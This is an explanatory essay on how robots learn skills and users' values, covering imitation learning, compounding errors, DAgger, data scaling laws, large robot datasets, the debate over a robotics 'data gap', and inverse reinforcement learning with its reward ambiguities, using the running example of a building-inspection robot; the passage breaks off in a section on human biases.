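# Learning what people want when robots have little data: the limits of large datasets and the use of direct human feedback

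## What a robot has to learn from people

A robot that works with people has to know how to do its job and which results those people prefer. Engineers usually supply both kinds of knowledge by recording people performing a task and training a model on the recordings. For some jobs, though, the recordings don't exist, cost too much to make, or reflect the preferences of people other than the one now in charge. *Value elicitation* is another way to find out what a person prefers. The robot asks a question, proposes a plan or offers a choice, and a program estimates from the answers how much that person cares about each thing at stake. It is still unclear how far value elicitation can replace large datasets and how far it depends on them.

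### Skill and values

A robot's *policy* is the rule that determines what it does in each situation. A good policy for opening doors turns the camera image of a handle into the arm movements that open the door. A standard way to give a robot this kind of skill is to have it copy people. *Adapting Generalist Robot Policies with Semantic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this works with large datasets. A person steers the robot by remote control while a computer records each situation and the action the person chose. This recording, called a *demonstration*, is added to the dataset with a command in ordinary language. *Imitation learning* then adjusts the policy until, given a situation and a command, it produces the action the person took.

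Researchers now train single models this way for many tasks at once. These generalist policies take in images and a language instruction and output movements, and the recent ones build on models already trained on images and text. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports promising advances in their dexterity and in the range of tasks they can handle. But they are still brittle, and moving the camera or changing where the robot and objects start usually hurts their performance more than changing the lighting or background.

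Even if engineers fixed all of that, the robot could still do the wrong thing very competently. A command like "search the ground floor" names a task but doesn't specify whether the person would rather have the search done fast or thoroughly. That depends on the person's *values*, meaning which outcomes they prefer and by how much.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out a research programme that separates skill from values. The system first learns from the user what to achieve (the "What?") and then trains a policy to achieve it (the "How?"). The "What?" is represented by a *reward function*, which gives higher scores to outcomes the person likes better. This separation helps engineers tell what went wrong. If a robot comes back from a building without samples, its gripper may have dropped them, or it may have gone straight past them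 because its reward function put too much weight on speed. These failures look the same from outside, but the robot needs more practice to fix the first, while engineers need to talk to the operator to fix the second. Engineers can also swap in a more skilful policy later without questioning the person again.

The programme of Leike and colleagues rests on an assumption, which they state openly: for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour that leads to it. Someone who could never steer a robot through rubble can still say which of two results is better. (This presumes that the person can tell what the results were, which is not always so.)

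Data about skill also transfer from one person to another better than data about values. A door handle works the same way for everybody, so one operator's demonstrations can train a robot that will work for someone else. But Boutilier (2002), discussing decision software in general in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, points out that utility functions (roughly what roboticists call reward functions) can vary widely from user to user even when everything else about the decision stays fixed.

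*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) gives a medical example of what happens when people ignore individual preferences. Two prenatal tests could detect chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome early in pregnancy, but both raised the risk of miscarriage. Researchers can learn those risks from data. Asking every patient about her preferences is slow, however, so clinicians often used one "universal" utility function, which led to a uniform recommendation that all women over 35 have a test. Chajewska and colleagues found that the best choice depended considerably on how the patient felt about having a child with Down's syndrome and about having a miscarriage. The recommendation ignored these differences between patients, and more data on the tests' accuracy would not have fixed that.

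### A robot in a damaged building

Take a robot that inspects a damaged building while its operator waits outside. Two things about the outcome matter to the operator: how much of the allotted time the robot saves, in units of ten minutes, and how many samples of the building material it collects. Researchers call measurable aspects like these *features*. The operator's *value weights* are numbers that state how much each feature matters. Time saved has the weight *w*, a number between 0 and 1, and samples have the weight 1 − *w*. The simplest reward function multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

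reward = *w* × (time saved) + (1 − *w*) × (samples collected)

Suppose the robot can take one of two routes. The short route saves twenty minutes, which is two units, and yields one sample, so it scores 2*w* + (1 − *w*), or 1 + *w*. The long route saves no time and yields four samples, so it scores 4(1 − *w*). An operator with a storm coming in might have a *w* of 0.8, which gives the short route 1.8 and the long one 0.8. An operator who needs to know whether there is asbestos in the walls might have a *w* of 0.3, which gives the short route 1.3 and the long one 2.8. The routes tie at *w* = 0.6. The right choice changes with *w*, even though the robot, the building and the skill are the same in both cases.

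The weights act as an exchange rate between time and samples. At *w* = 0.6, ten minutes are worth 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or one and a half samples. The value of *w* depends on the units, so if time is counted in single minutes, the same preference gives a *w* of about 0.13. An operator who says "time is 60 per cent of what matters to me" has therefore not specified a definite trade-off. The operator could specify one by saying they would give up at most three samples to save twenty minutes.

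Adding up the features assumes something about the person's preferences. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) sets out when that assumption holds. If a person's preferences among gambles on either feature never depend on the level of the other, the utility function is either a weighted sum or a variant with an extra term that multiplies the features together. It is the weighted sum if the weights add to 1. The assumption could easily fail for the inspection robot. If the laboratory closes at five and the samples are useless after that, the worth of a sample depends on the time saved, and no choice of *w* describes the operator's preferences correctly.

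Still, two features can capture much of what a person wants. Keeney tried the method with the nurse who ordered blood for the blood bank of the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts. She had to trade off shortages, when a doctor asks for blood the hospital doesn't have, against waste, when blood passes its legal lifetime (twenty-one days in most American hospitals at the time) before anyone uses it. Keeney checked the independence conditions with her and arrived at a utility function that he thought represented her preferences reasonably well. He also thought the assessment went very smoothly, though the nurse had no formal scientific training.

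The inspection robot's operator presumably doesn't know *w* as a number. Leike and colleagues note that users often have only an implicit understanding of their objective, and *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives driving as an example of a task where it may be hard to write down exactly how different considerations trade off. So the robot has to learn *w* indirectly, through a *query*, which is anything it presents to a person to get feedback, such as a question in words, a proposed route to accept or reject, or a pair of recordings to compare. Boutilier counts any interaction with the user as a possible, though noisy, source of information about preferences.

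A single query can be enough for the robot to choose a route. If it offers both routes and the operator picks the long one, then *w* is below 0.6, assuming the operator answered reliably. The robot still doesn't know whether *w* is 0.5 or 0.1, but either value leads to the same choice. Boutilier argues that a system can usually make the best decision without fully knowing the user's preferences. If rubble blocks the long route, the robot doesn't need to ask about *w* at all.

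### The case against relying on large datasets

Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, make the argument for asking people directly. Their target is inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward function from recorded behaviour. They object, to begin with, that human data can be "expensive, if not impossible" to acquire in fields such as the military and health care. They add that dependence on large datasets keeps these methods out of situations where a robot must learn during the task itself, in real time, from the person it is working with. Elsewhere they observe that human needs can be too diverse for anyone to code into a robot beforehand. Their own system, which they tried out in a computer game, has robot scouts propose moves to a human commander and learn the commander's value weights from the replies. (They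 call the weights a "value function", a term that means something else in reinforcement learning, namely the total reward to expect from a given situation onwards.)

The objection about cost is the weaker of the two. Yuan and colleagues give no figures for it, it depends on the field, and it could weaken as recording gets cheaper. The objection about timing seems harder to answer. Somebody has to collect a dataset before the job starts, but the operator outside the building may change priorities halfway through, for example when an aftershock makes time matter more than samples, and data from earlier inspections won't include that change.

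But the argument applies to values, not to skill. A robot with an accurate estimate of *w* still can't climb a staircase if nothing in its training covered staircases. Old data could also still be useful during a new task. For example, the robot might use records of what earlier operators preferred to decide where to start looking.

### Where value elicitation comes from

Value elicitation in the full sense is finding out a person's value weights by interacting with them, through questions, proposals, comparisons or corrections. The idea predates the robots that now use it and comes from decision analysis, which helps people choose when their goals conflict and the outcomes are uncertain. The mathematician Howard Raiffa spent the summer of 1964 at the research organisation RAND, studying the methods behind its reports, and found that they often took too little account of competing objectives.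 As he recalls in Raiffa (2002), *Decision Analysis*, "the hard drove out the soft". He and his doctoral student Ralph Keeney later developed multi-attribute utility theory, the mathematics of scoring outcomes on several features at once. Their 1976 book, reissued as Keeney and Raiffa (1993), *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, describes how a "confused decision maker" can systematically probe his own feelings about hard trade-offs. Keeney and Sicherman (1975), *An Interactive Computer Program for Assessing and Analyzing Preferences Concerning Multiple Objectives*, had already described software that calculated a person's weights from their trade-offs, such as two outcomes they liked equally well. The software helped with the decision, but the person still made it. By the time of Boutilier's paper, computer scientists had begun to consider software that decides on the user's behalf, which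 also has to work out which questions are worth the user's trouble. Boutilier therefore assigned each question a penalty and treated the whole exchange as one planning problem, in which the software repeatedly chooses whether to ask another question or stop and decide. A robot with an operator waiting outside faces the same choice.

The prenatal study offers some early evidence on whether a few questions can replace a lot of data. Chajewska and colleagues' program chose its questions one at a time and stopped once the expected loss from a wrong recommendation was small enough. In a model with 108 possible outcomes, it needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, with the looser of two stopping thresholds, and 5.9 to 9.0 with the stricter one.

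Those numbers are very small, but the program already had an estimate of what patients tend to prefer before it asked its first question. The estimate came from a small dataset about other people's values, 51 interviews with pregnant women in an earlier study. (Chajewska and colleagues built the estimate from four fifths of the records at a time and tested the program on the remaining fifth.) The test patients were records too, so unlike live patients, they couldn't grow tired or misunderstand a question. Chajewska and colleagues say that people find such questions hard, need training beforehand, and still give inconsistent answers in a significant share of cases.

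So it isn't obvious that asking people works better than learning from datasets, and three questions need answers first. The first is whether datasets fall short because they contain too little or because recordings leave out something that no amount of recording would supply. The second is how elicitation produces an estimate of *w* from a handful of answers, and how many answers it takes. The third is what happens when the person can't see the robot's surroundings. The operator outside the building may not know that a stairwell has collapsed, and may send the robot up it or reject a good detour because it looks like a waste of time.

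## Why learning from recorded examples takes so much data

If a robot's policy is trained on recordings of a few people opening doors, the robot will probably fail at the first unfamiliar handle, because the recordings show only a few handles. It will probably also fail quite often at familiar handles. Those failures have more to do with what happens after the robot makes a small mistake, and theorists are still working out how bad that problem is.

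### Copying one action at a time

The most common form of imitation learning is *behavioural cloning*. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes recordings made by remote control, or *teleoperation*, which contain the robot's state (its joint angles, for example), the pictures from its cameras and the movements the person commands. One recording of somebody opening a door provides hundreds of examples, each pairing an observation with an action. In one, the handle is ten centimetres ahead and slightly to the left, and the arm moves forward and left.

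Training goes through these pairs again and again. The model takes an observation and predicts the action. A program compares the prediction with what the person did and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, by a small amount in the direction that shrinks the difference. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, write the goal as choosing the policy π that makes this sum as large as possible:

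sum over all recorded pairs of log π(action | observation)

Here π(action | observation) is the probability that the policy assigns to the recorded action, given what the robot observed. The loss is large when this probability is near zero, because its logarithm is then a large negative number.

The training objective adds up how closely a policy matches the person's action at each recorded moment, regardless of whether the door opened. It covers only situations that the person got into, and the robot will get into others.

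### How small errors add up

Suppose a robot arm opening a door comes in a centimetre too low. The people in the recordings knew how to open doors, so they never gripped that low, and the model has no example of what to do next. Its next movement is more of a guess, which may take the arm lower still. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that this breaks an assumption behind most statistical learning, that the examples a model meets in use come from the same source as its training examples and don't depend on each other. A robot's movement changes what it sees next, whereas a spam filter's mistake on one email doesn't change the next email.

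An earlier theorem by Ross and Bagnell, also from 2010, puts a limit on the damage. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let each step cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as it gets). Let ε be the policy's error rate in the situations the expert got into, averaged over the steps. Then

extra cost compared with the expert ≤ T² × ε

With an error rate of 0.01 and a task of 100 steps, the theorem's limit is 100 × 100 × 0.01 = 100 mistakes. A 100-step task can't have more than 100 mistakes, so the theorem doesn't rule out the possibility that a policy that copies the expert 99 times in 100 could go wrong at every step.

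A policy with an average error rate of 1 per cent on the expert's recordings can still get every step of a 100-step task wrong, because all of its errors can fall on the first step. Suppose it always gets that step wrong but copies the expert perfectly in every later situation from the recordings. If the wrong first step leads somewhere that no recording covers, the robot can get the other 99 steps wrong too. Spreading the mistakes out helps somewhat. With a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step and no way back afterwards, the robot spends about 37 of the 100 steps off course on average.

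Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It starts like behavioural cloning, by training a policy on an expert's recordings. The robot then runs that policy, and the expert states which action they would have taken in each situation the robot reached. These answers are added to the dataset, so it comes to include the situations that the robot's own errors lead to. A new policy is trained on the whole dataset, and the cycle repeats.

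DAgger guarantees an extra cost of at most about u × T × ε, plus a constant. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can correct the mistake within a step or so, u is about 1, and the limit in the example is roughly 100 × 0.01 = 1, compared with 100 for behavioural cloning. When nobody can correct it (the robot has gone down the stairwell), u can be as large as T, and the limit is back at 100. The comparison also slightly favours DAgger, whose ε may well be higher because it is the error rate in the situations the robot itself reaches, which are more varied.

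Ross and colleagues tested behavioural cloning and DAgger on video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a human expert drove around a track that floats in space, where a bad turn sends the kart over the edge. Behavioural cloning didn't improve as the expert drove more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training, each with about one lap of data. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy had no examples of what to do right up against one, and Mario often got stuck there. More recordings of the same expert didn't fix this.

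DAgger already relies on human feedback, but people only specify which action the robot should take, which needn't reveal what they care about. An expert also has to label every situation the robot gets into by mistake. Someone has to let a partly trained robot make those mistakes, which is harmless in a racing game but riskier on a real staircase.

### What newer theory changes

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that learning from recordings alone needn't lead to the T² growth that many researchers had thought unavoidable. The older bound comes from counting wrong actions one step at a time. Foster and colleagues instead analysed whole runs, with training based on the logarithmic formula above, which engineers already use widely. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the gap between the expert's total reward and the learner's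 then grows only in proportion to T. If the total reward has a fixed ceiling (one point for opening a door, say, however many steps it takes), the gap doesn't grow with T at all.

The result holds only if the model can represent the expert's policy exactly and applies one policy throughout the task instead of learning a separate one for each step. Under those conditions, questioning the expert during training can't improve the worst case without some further assumption. Foster and colleagues also trained policies for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and performance didn't get worse as the tasks got longer. Even so, they think the instability of plain cloning and the benefits of asking an expert probably occur in practice, and that current theory is too coarse to explain them.

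Guarantees like Foster and colleagues' need the policy to match the expert's action exactly most of the time. A chess program can do that because it has a limited number of moves, but a robot joint can turn by 12.3 degrees or by 12.31, so a learned policy is almost always slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that in some systems with continuous actions the error grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even when the system itself damps small disturbances. The proof constructs two systems so similar that the learner has too few recordings to tell which one it is in. Any smooth, predictable policy that imitates the expert well will destabilise one of them, and small errors then compound. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands at all eventually worked better than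 every trained policy.

They also found that the error stays under control if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of situations. It can also help to use a *diffusion policy*, which starts from random noise and refines it into an action. Another option that can help is *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts several actions at a time. But if the system can be unstable to begin with, no method that learns only from the expert's recordings avoids the exponential growth.

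This is a worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that such systems exist, but opening a door may not be one of them. Foster and colleagues' simulated walker also has continuous actions, and its errors didn't grow with the length of the task. Still, nearly every large robot policy now uses action chunking, so it evidently helps with some problem that engineers have run into.

It has been rather unclear how chunking helps. A chunking policy predicts the next ten or twenty movements from one image and carries out several of them before using a new image. Lazzati and colleagues tested the usual explanations on 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and then on real robots. They found that chunking does reduce the build-up of errors. In the simulated tasks, however, a policy that predicted just one action from an older image did as well or better. People's movements matched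 what had been in view ten steps earlier better than what was in view at the time. Chunking also had a benefit similar to averaging the predictions of several models.

*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) examines what happens after a robot makes an error. Goyal injected small errors into the robot's actions, then had it either finish its current chunk of actions or take a new observation and replan. Neither reliably shrank the error. Goyal concludes that engineers should train policies explicitly on deviations, because standard imitation learning can't be relied on to produce recovery. This is much the same lesson as the one from the kart sixteen years earlier. A dataset therefore needs variety as well as good performances.

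### How much data one task needs

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, measured how much variety robots need in their training data. They collected over 40,000 demonstrations with a hand-held gripper and ran the trained robots more than 15,000 times. Most of the work involved pouring water from a bottle into a mug and putting a computer mouse on its pad. They varied the number of places, objects and demonstrations, and always tested the robot in places or with objects it hadn't trained on. Testers gave points for each stage of the task, and Lin and colleagues converted the points to a score between 0 and 1.

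The shortfall from a perfect score followed a rough power law:

1 − score = β × X^α

X is the number of training places, objects or pairs of the two, and α is negative, so the shortfall shrinks as X grows. When each place had its own object, recording more demonstrations of the same pairs stopped improving performance at 400 demonstrations for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32, which is 50 per pair each time. After that, a better way to improve the robot is to record demonstrations in new places.

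Lin and colleagues then applied the recipe, 32 pairs with 50 demonstrations each, to folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people gathered the data for both tasks in an afternoon. Across all four tasks, the robots succeeded in 85 to 92.5 per cent of attempts in new places with new objects.

An afternoon is not much, and this result counts against the idea that robot skills always need enormous datasets. The last few per cent are expensive, however. The mouse policy scored about 0.93 with 32 pairs, and the fitted curve predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs, about 37 times as many. At 50 demonstrations a pair, that makes nearly 60,000 demonstrations of putting a mouse on a mouse pad. (Lin and colleagues left the prediction untested, and the curve rests on six data points.)

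The study also trained a separate policy for each of four tasks. Lin and colleagues expect that a policy able to take on entirely new tasks would need data from thousands of tasks. The part of the model that processes pictures had also already trained on a large collection of ordinary images. Without that step, the score for pouring water dropped from 0.90 to 0.03.

Precision has a price of its own. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained simulated robots to push a peg into a hole, stack slender blocks and roll a ball to a target, with more or less room for error each time. The number of demonstrations N that a given success rate required followed the formula

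log N = m ÷ (P − c) + n

P is the room for error in millimetres (for the peg, the clearance between peg and hole), c is the finest precision the system can reach, and m and n are constants that Xu and colleagues fitted to the results. As P approaches c, the fraction grows without bound and N grows faster than exponentially.

For the peg, c was 2.35 millimetres. If the logarithms are base 2, which makes the published constants consistent, a 70 per cent success rate takes about 700 demonstrations at a clearance of 10 millimetres, 9,000 at 5 and 100,000 at 4. The larger figures are extrapolations, but an engineer who halves the clearance should still expect to need far more than twice as much data.

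Changing the system worked better than adding data. Without the camera on the robot's wrist, c rose to 3.85 millimetres. It fell to 1.27 when Xu and colleagues replaced the program that supplied the demonstrations. The original program cautiously made small corrections at the edge of the hole and succeeded about 98 per cent of the time at 5 millimetres. The replacement went straight in and succeeded only about half the time, but Xu and colleagues kept just its successes. Those were easier to copy because the observations gave a clearer indication of which movement should come next. These results come from simulation, so the exact numbers may not carry over to real robots.

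### How much data exists

Teleoperation produces data that fit the robot exactly, because they come from that robot. But each hour of data requires a robot and a person. Potter adds that the controls are clumsy, that the person often can't feel what the gripper touches, and that only a fraction of the recordings is useful for training. According to *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026), 50 people spent 12 months gathering the 350 hours of data in DROID, a large academic dataset that covers 564 scenes. That is an average of seven hours of data per person over the year.

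Recording people without any robot is much cheaper. The first release of HubEgo-100K, which Amirian and colleagues published in November, contains over 10,000 hours of video from 12,227 people who did their ordinary work with a phone strapped to their heads. Another collection, Egocentric-100K, has ten times as much. But such video shows what a human hand did and contains no commands for a robot's motors, so engineers have to find another way to translate the hand's movements into the robot's.

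The largest of these collections belongs to Generalist, a company that trains robot models on it. In November 2025, the company's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of people and devices handling objects, growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. By April 2026, when Generalist announced its next model, GEN-1, the total had passed half a million hours.

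| Dataset | Hours | As continuous time | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | 350 | 15 days | teleoperated robot arms |
| HubEgo-100K, first release | 10,124 | 1.2 years | people at work, head-mounted phone |
| Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | 11 years | manual labour, head-mounted camera |
| GEN-0 | 270,000 | 31 years | handling of objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces |
| GEN-1 | over 500,000 | over 57 years | people's activities, wearable devices |

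The GEN-0 results support the view that more data keeps helping. Generalist trained copies of the model on different amounts of data, then gave each copy the same extra training on 16 sets of tasks. The error in predicting the next action fell as a power law in the amount of initial training data, and success on real robots rose. Small models eventually stopped benefiting from more data, while larger ones kept improving. Generalist also found that quality and diversity mattered more than volume, which fits what Lin and colleagues saw on a far smaller scale.

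GEN-1 then needed only about an hour of robot data per task. It succeeded 99 per cent of the time at servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones, though not every task Generalist tried reached that rate. On those three tasks, GEN-0 averaged 64 per cent, and a version without the earlier training averaged 19 per cent.

That hour came after half a million hours of training on recordings from devices that people wore. Those recordings contained no robot data, so the model apparently learned something about handling objects that carries over from human hands to grippers. Similarly, in the prenatal study by Chajewska and colleagues, a few questions were enough because the program already had an estimate from earlier interviews. In both cases, most of the data came from other people and was collected well before the job started.

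### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known argument that robots lack data comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimates, using standard conversions from words and images to time, that a person would need about 100,000 years to take in all the text and images used to train large vision-language models. He takes the estimate from a post on X by Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The order of magnitude seems right. Potter puts the training data of the biggest models at tens of trillions of tokens, or word fragments. Twenty trillion tokens are roughly fifteen trillion words, which would take about 114,000 years to read at 250 words a minute, day and night.

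To learn from recorded examples, a robot needs video paired with motor commands. The largest teleoperation dataset that Goldberg knew of contained about one year of such data and took a little under a year to collect. At that pace, collecting a robot dataset the size of ChatGPT's training data would take another 100,000 years.

Goldberg doesn't expect anyone to wait that long. He accepts that data will eventually produce general-purpose robots and wants to know when. He considers three other sources of data. Simulation works well for robots that walk or fly, but it is unreliable for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a gripper drop a glass of water. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but nobody can yet recover finger movements from it precisely enough. The third source is robots that already do paid work. Those at Goldberg's company, Ambi Robotics, gathered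 22 years of data in four years by sorting parcels. He recommends using conventional engineering to help get such robots into service, then collecting data as they work.

Supporters of scaling reply that it is already working. In May 2025, Goldberg moderated a debate among six roboticists at a conference in Atlanta on whether data will solve robotics. *Science Robotics* published it as Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025), *Data will solve robotics and automation*, and MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* summarises the arguments. Russ Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples, adjusting its grip to each one. He said that as the dataset grew to cover more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers used to program by hand. Aude Billard argued that real-world data are scarce and the variety of tasks is endless,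 so scaling without underlying structure risks producing brittle systems. Leslie Kaelbling worried about systems that "work, until they suddenly don't", which she considered unacceptable where safety is at stake.

As a forecast, the 100,000-year figure depended on the pace of collection staying the same, but the pace has increased. Three months after Goldberg's article, Generalist was adding more than a year of recordings every week. Filling the gap at that pace would still take about 1,700 years. But the comparison also depends on a robot needing as many hours of data as a person would spend reading a language model's training data, and there is no particular reason why it should. GEN-1 folds boxes reliably after training on about 57 years of recordings. Goldberg could fairly object that most of the new hours contain no motor commands, and that folding boxes is much narrower than general-purpose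 work.

Companies still disagree about whether robotics has enough data. Generalist said in 2025 that robotics is "no longer limited by data". *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (Lichtenberg, 30 November 2026) quotes a founder of the warehouse robot company Dexory, who said that the industry doesn't have enough data to train its machines properly. Both companies have a commercial interest in the question, since Generalist sells access to its models and Dexory sells the data that its robots collect.

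Lack of data seems to be becoming less of a problem for common tasks in ordinary places. As a result, Yuan and colleagues' objection that human data can be too expensive to acquire has weakened since 2022, at least for skills that thousands of people use every day and don't mind recording.

### Cases that more collection doesn't reach

Even a very large set of recordings may contain few examples of a rare emergency. Daniela Rus, who argued on Tedrake's side, said that recordings of real activity capture rare but critical events that hand-written models would miss, and that is surely true of an ingredient slipping in a kitchen. But if a floor gives way once in 100,000 hours of building inspections (an invented figure), half a million hours of recordings would contain about five examples, each in a different building. Lin and colleagues needed fifty demonstrations in each of 32 places for pouring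 water. Collectors can't stage many collapses, and it would be dangerous to send thousands of people with head-mounted phones into buildings that might collapse. The inspection robot might practise crossing rubble in simulation, but prising a sample out of a damaged wall involves the kind of contact that simulators model poorly.

Private life is missing from the dataset for a better reason. Amirian and colleagues screen their footage for children, other people's faces, and private text such as documents and screens. They cut flagged stretches with a five-second margin and withhold some segments altogether. Anyone who collects video in homes ought to do something similar. But this means the dataset shows many hands at work and very little of the people around them. A robot that helps a family at home has to deal with those people all day.

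New users may also differ in what they want from a robot. Generalist raises this problem in its announcement of GEN-1, a model that improvises, for instance by shaking a bag to settle an object inside it. This may delight one customer but worry another who has packed something fragile. Generalist writes that success in robotics is "ultimately user-defined", and it counts improvised behaviour as a possible liability as well as a strength. Users can correct a trained robot, but somebody first has to find out what they want.

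The operator outside the damaged building is in this position, because half a million hours of other people's work don't contain this operator's *w*. Recording the operator at work wouldn't be enough either, because people with quite different value weights can behave in exactly the same way.

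## Why recorded behaviour leaves a person's values uncertain

The usual way to infer values from recorded behaviour is *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). IRL starts with demonstrations and searches for a reward function that would explain them, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. For the damaged building, the input might be a log of the routes an operator chose on fifty inspections, and the output would be an estimate of *w*, the weight the operator gives to time saved.

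Unlike a copied policy, a reward function can help a robot choose a route in a building where nobody has recorded anything, as long as the robot can predict what each route would lead to. But many different reward functions may fit the recorded behaviour, and recording more of it may not narrow them down.

### How inverse reinforcement learning works

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the maximum-entropy form as the most popular version of IRL. Entropy here measures how unpredictable a policy's choices are. The method considers every policy that would produce the same average feature totals as the recordings, meaning the same time saved and the same number of samples. It then picks the most unpredictable of these policies, because any more regular pattern would be an assumption that the recordings don't support. When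 each route has a definite outcome, this leads to one formula:

probability of a route = exp(reward of that route) ÷ sum of exp(reward) over all routes

Here exp(x) is 2.718 to the power x. The formula is a form of the Boltzmann-rational model, which assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always.

To find the weights, a program starts with a guess and uses the formula to predict how often the operator would take each route. It then compares the predicted feature totals with the recorded ones. If the operator's routes saved more time than predicted, the program raises the weight on saving time. It repeats these steps until the totals match. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this gives the same answer as choosing the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

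Of the two earlier routes, the short one saves two units of time and yields one sample, while the long one saves no time and yields four. If the operator took the short route on eight inspections out of ten, the averages are 1.6 units saved and 1.6 samples. At *w* = 0.6 the routes tie, so the formula predicts an even split, with averages of 1 unit and 2.5 samples. The program raises *w* until the predicted averages match the operator's, at about 0.88.

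If the operator took the short route all ten times, the program would set *w* to its maximum of 1, as though samples were worthless. But a completely consistent operator with a *w* of 0.61 would have made the same ten choices. A thousand more records of the short route wouldn't show which value is right, because the estimate of 1 comes from the assumption about how erratically people choose.

IRL can still work very well at large scale. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is its largest published application, in which Barnes and colleagues used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate what travellers want from a route. Recommendations based on these estimates improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Presumably those recommendations went to people much like the recorded travellers, on much the same roads. The inspection robot's new cases are less like its recorded ones, because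 each damaged building is different and so is the damage.

### Many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, treated this ambiguity as a key issue. In an extreme case, the reward function gives every outcome zero, so whatever the person did was as good as the alternatives. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that researchers often use this example of a constant reward that explains any behaviour. The maximum-entropy formula, however, rules it out for a consistent operator, because equal rewards would predict random choices.

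Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which route is best, so it is harmless if the robot only needs to pick a route. But *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) points out that rescaled rewards can produce exactly the same choices if the assumed amount of noise in those choices changes with them. An operator who slightly prefers the short route and chooses consistently can therefore look the same as one who strongly prefers it but chooses erratically.

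*Shaping* causes more trouble. Suppose a reward function gives the robot 3 extra points for entering a stairwell and takes away 3 points when it leaves. Any route that goes in and comes out again has the same total as before, so the best route stays the same. More generally, one can assign a number to every place and add to each step the number of the place the robot enters, minus the number of the place it leaves. (If the robot discounts later rewards, the first of these numbers has to shrink by the same factor.)

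This becomes a practical problem when the learned function attaches points to actions. For example, a laboratory behind the left-hand door on a landing might contain samples worth 3 points. One reward function gives the 3 points for collecting the samples, and another for going through the left-hand door. Both lead to the same behaviour in the building as it was recorded. If the laboratory floor then collapses, the first function no longer gives the robot any reason to go through the door, but the second still rewards it for doing so.

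Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions would remain possible after unlimited demonstrations. If the robot only has to find the best behaviour in the environment where people made the recordings, the ambiguity is mostly harmless, because the remaining reward functions produce the same behaviour. If the robot moves to an environment where actions lead to different places, however, the learned rewards for those actions could be almost anything, provided the reward function can depend on where an action leads. Rewards can also vary widely in places that an expert never visits. For example, if an operator never uses the long corridor, the recordings don't show what they would think of the results of using it.

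Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues that shows the difference in practice. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk from demonstrations, and then the researchers disabled two of its legs. One method had learned rewards that depended on the original conditions, and the robot failed completely when it used them. Another method had separated the reward for being somewhere from the value of what could come next, and its reward function allowed the robot to learn a new way to crawl. The guarantee for the second method requires that actions have predictable results and that rewards depend only on where the robot is. These conditions may not hold in a building that is still shifting.

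*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that demonstrations by the same person in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward function, apart from a constant that doesn't affect behaviour. Researchers may therefore learn more about an operator's values from logs of two very different buildings than from a much longer log of one. However, the proof assumes that the operator's values stay the same and that researchers know how the operator turns values into choices.

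### Values, beliefs and mistakes

People's choices also reflect their beliefs and their mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A program that treats the student's choices as roughly rational might infer that the student wanted to lose sleep and finish late, whereas anyone who has written a paper would infer that the student underestimated how long it would take.

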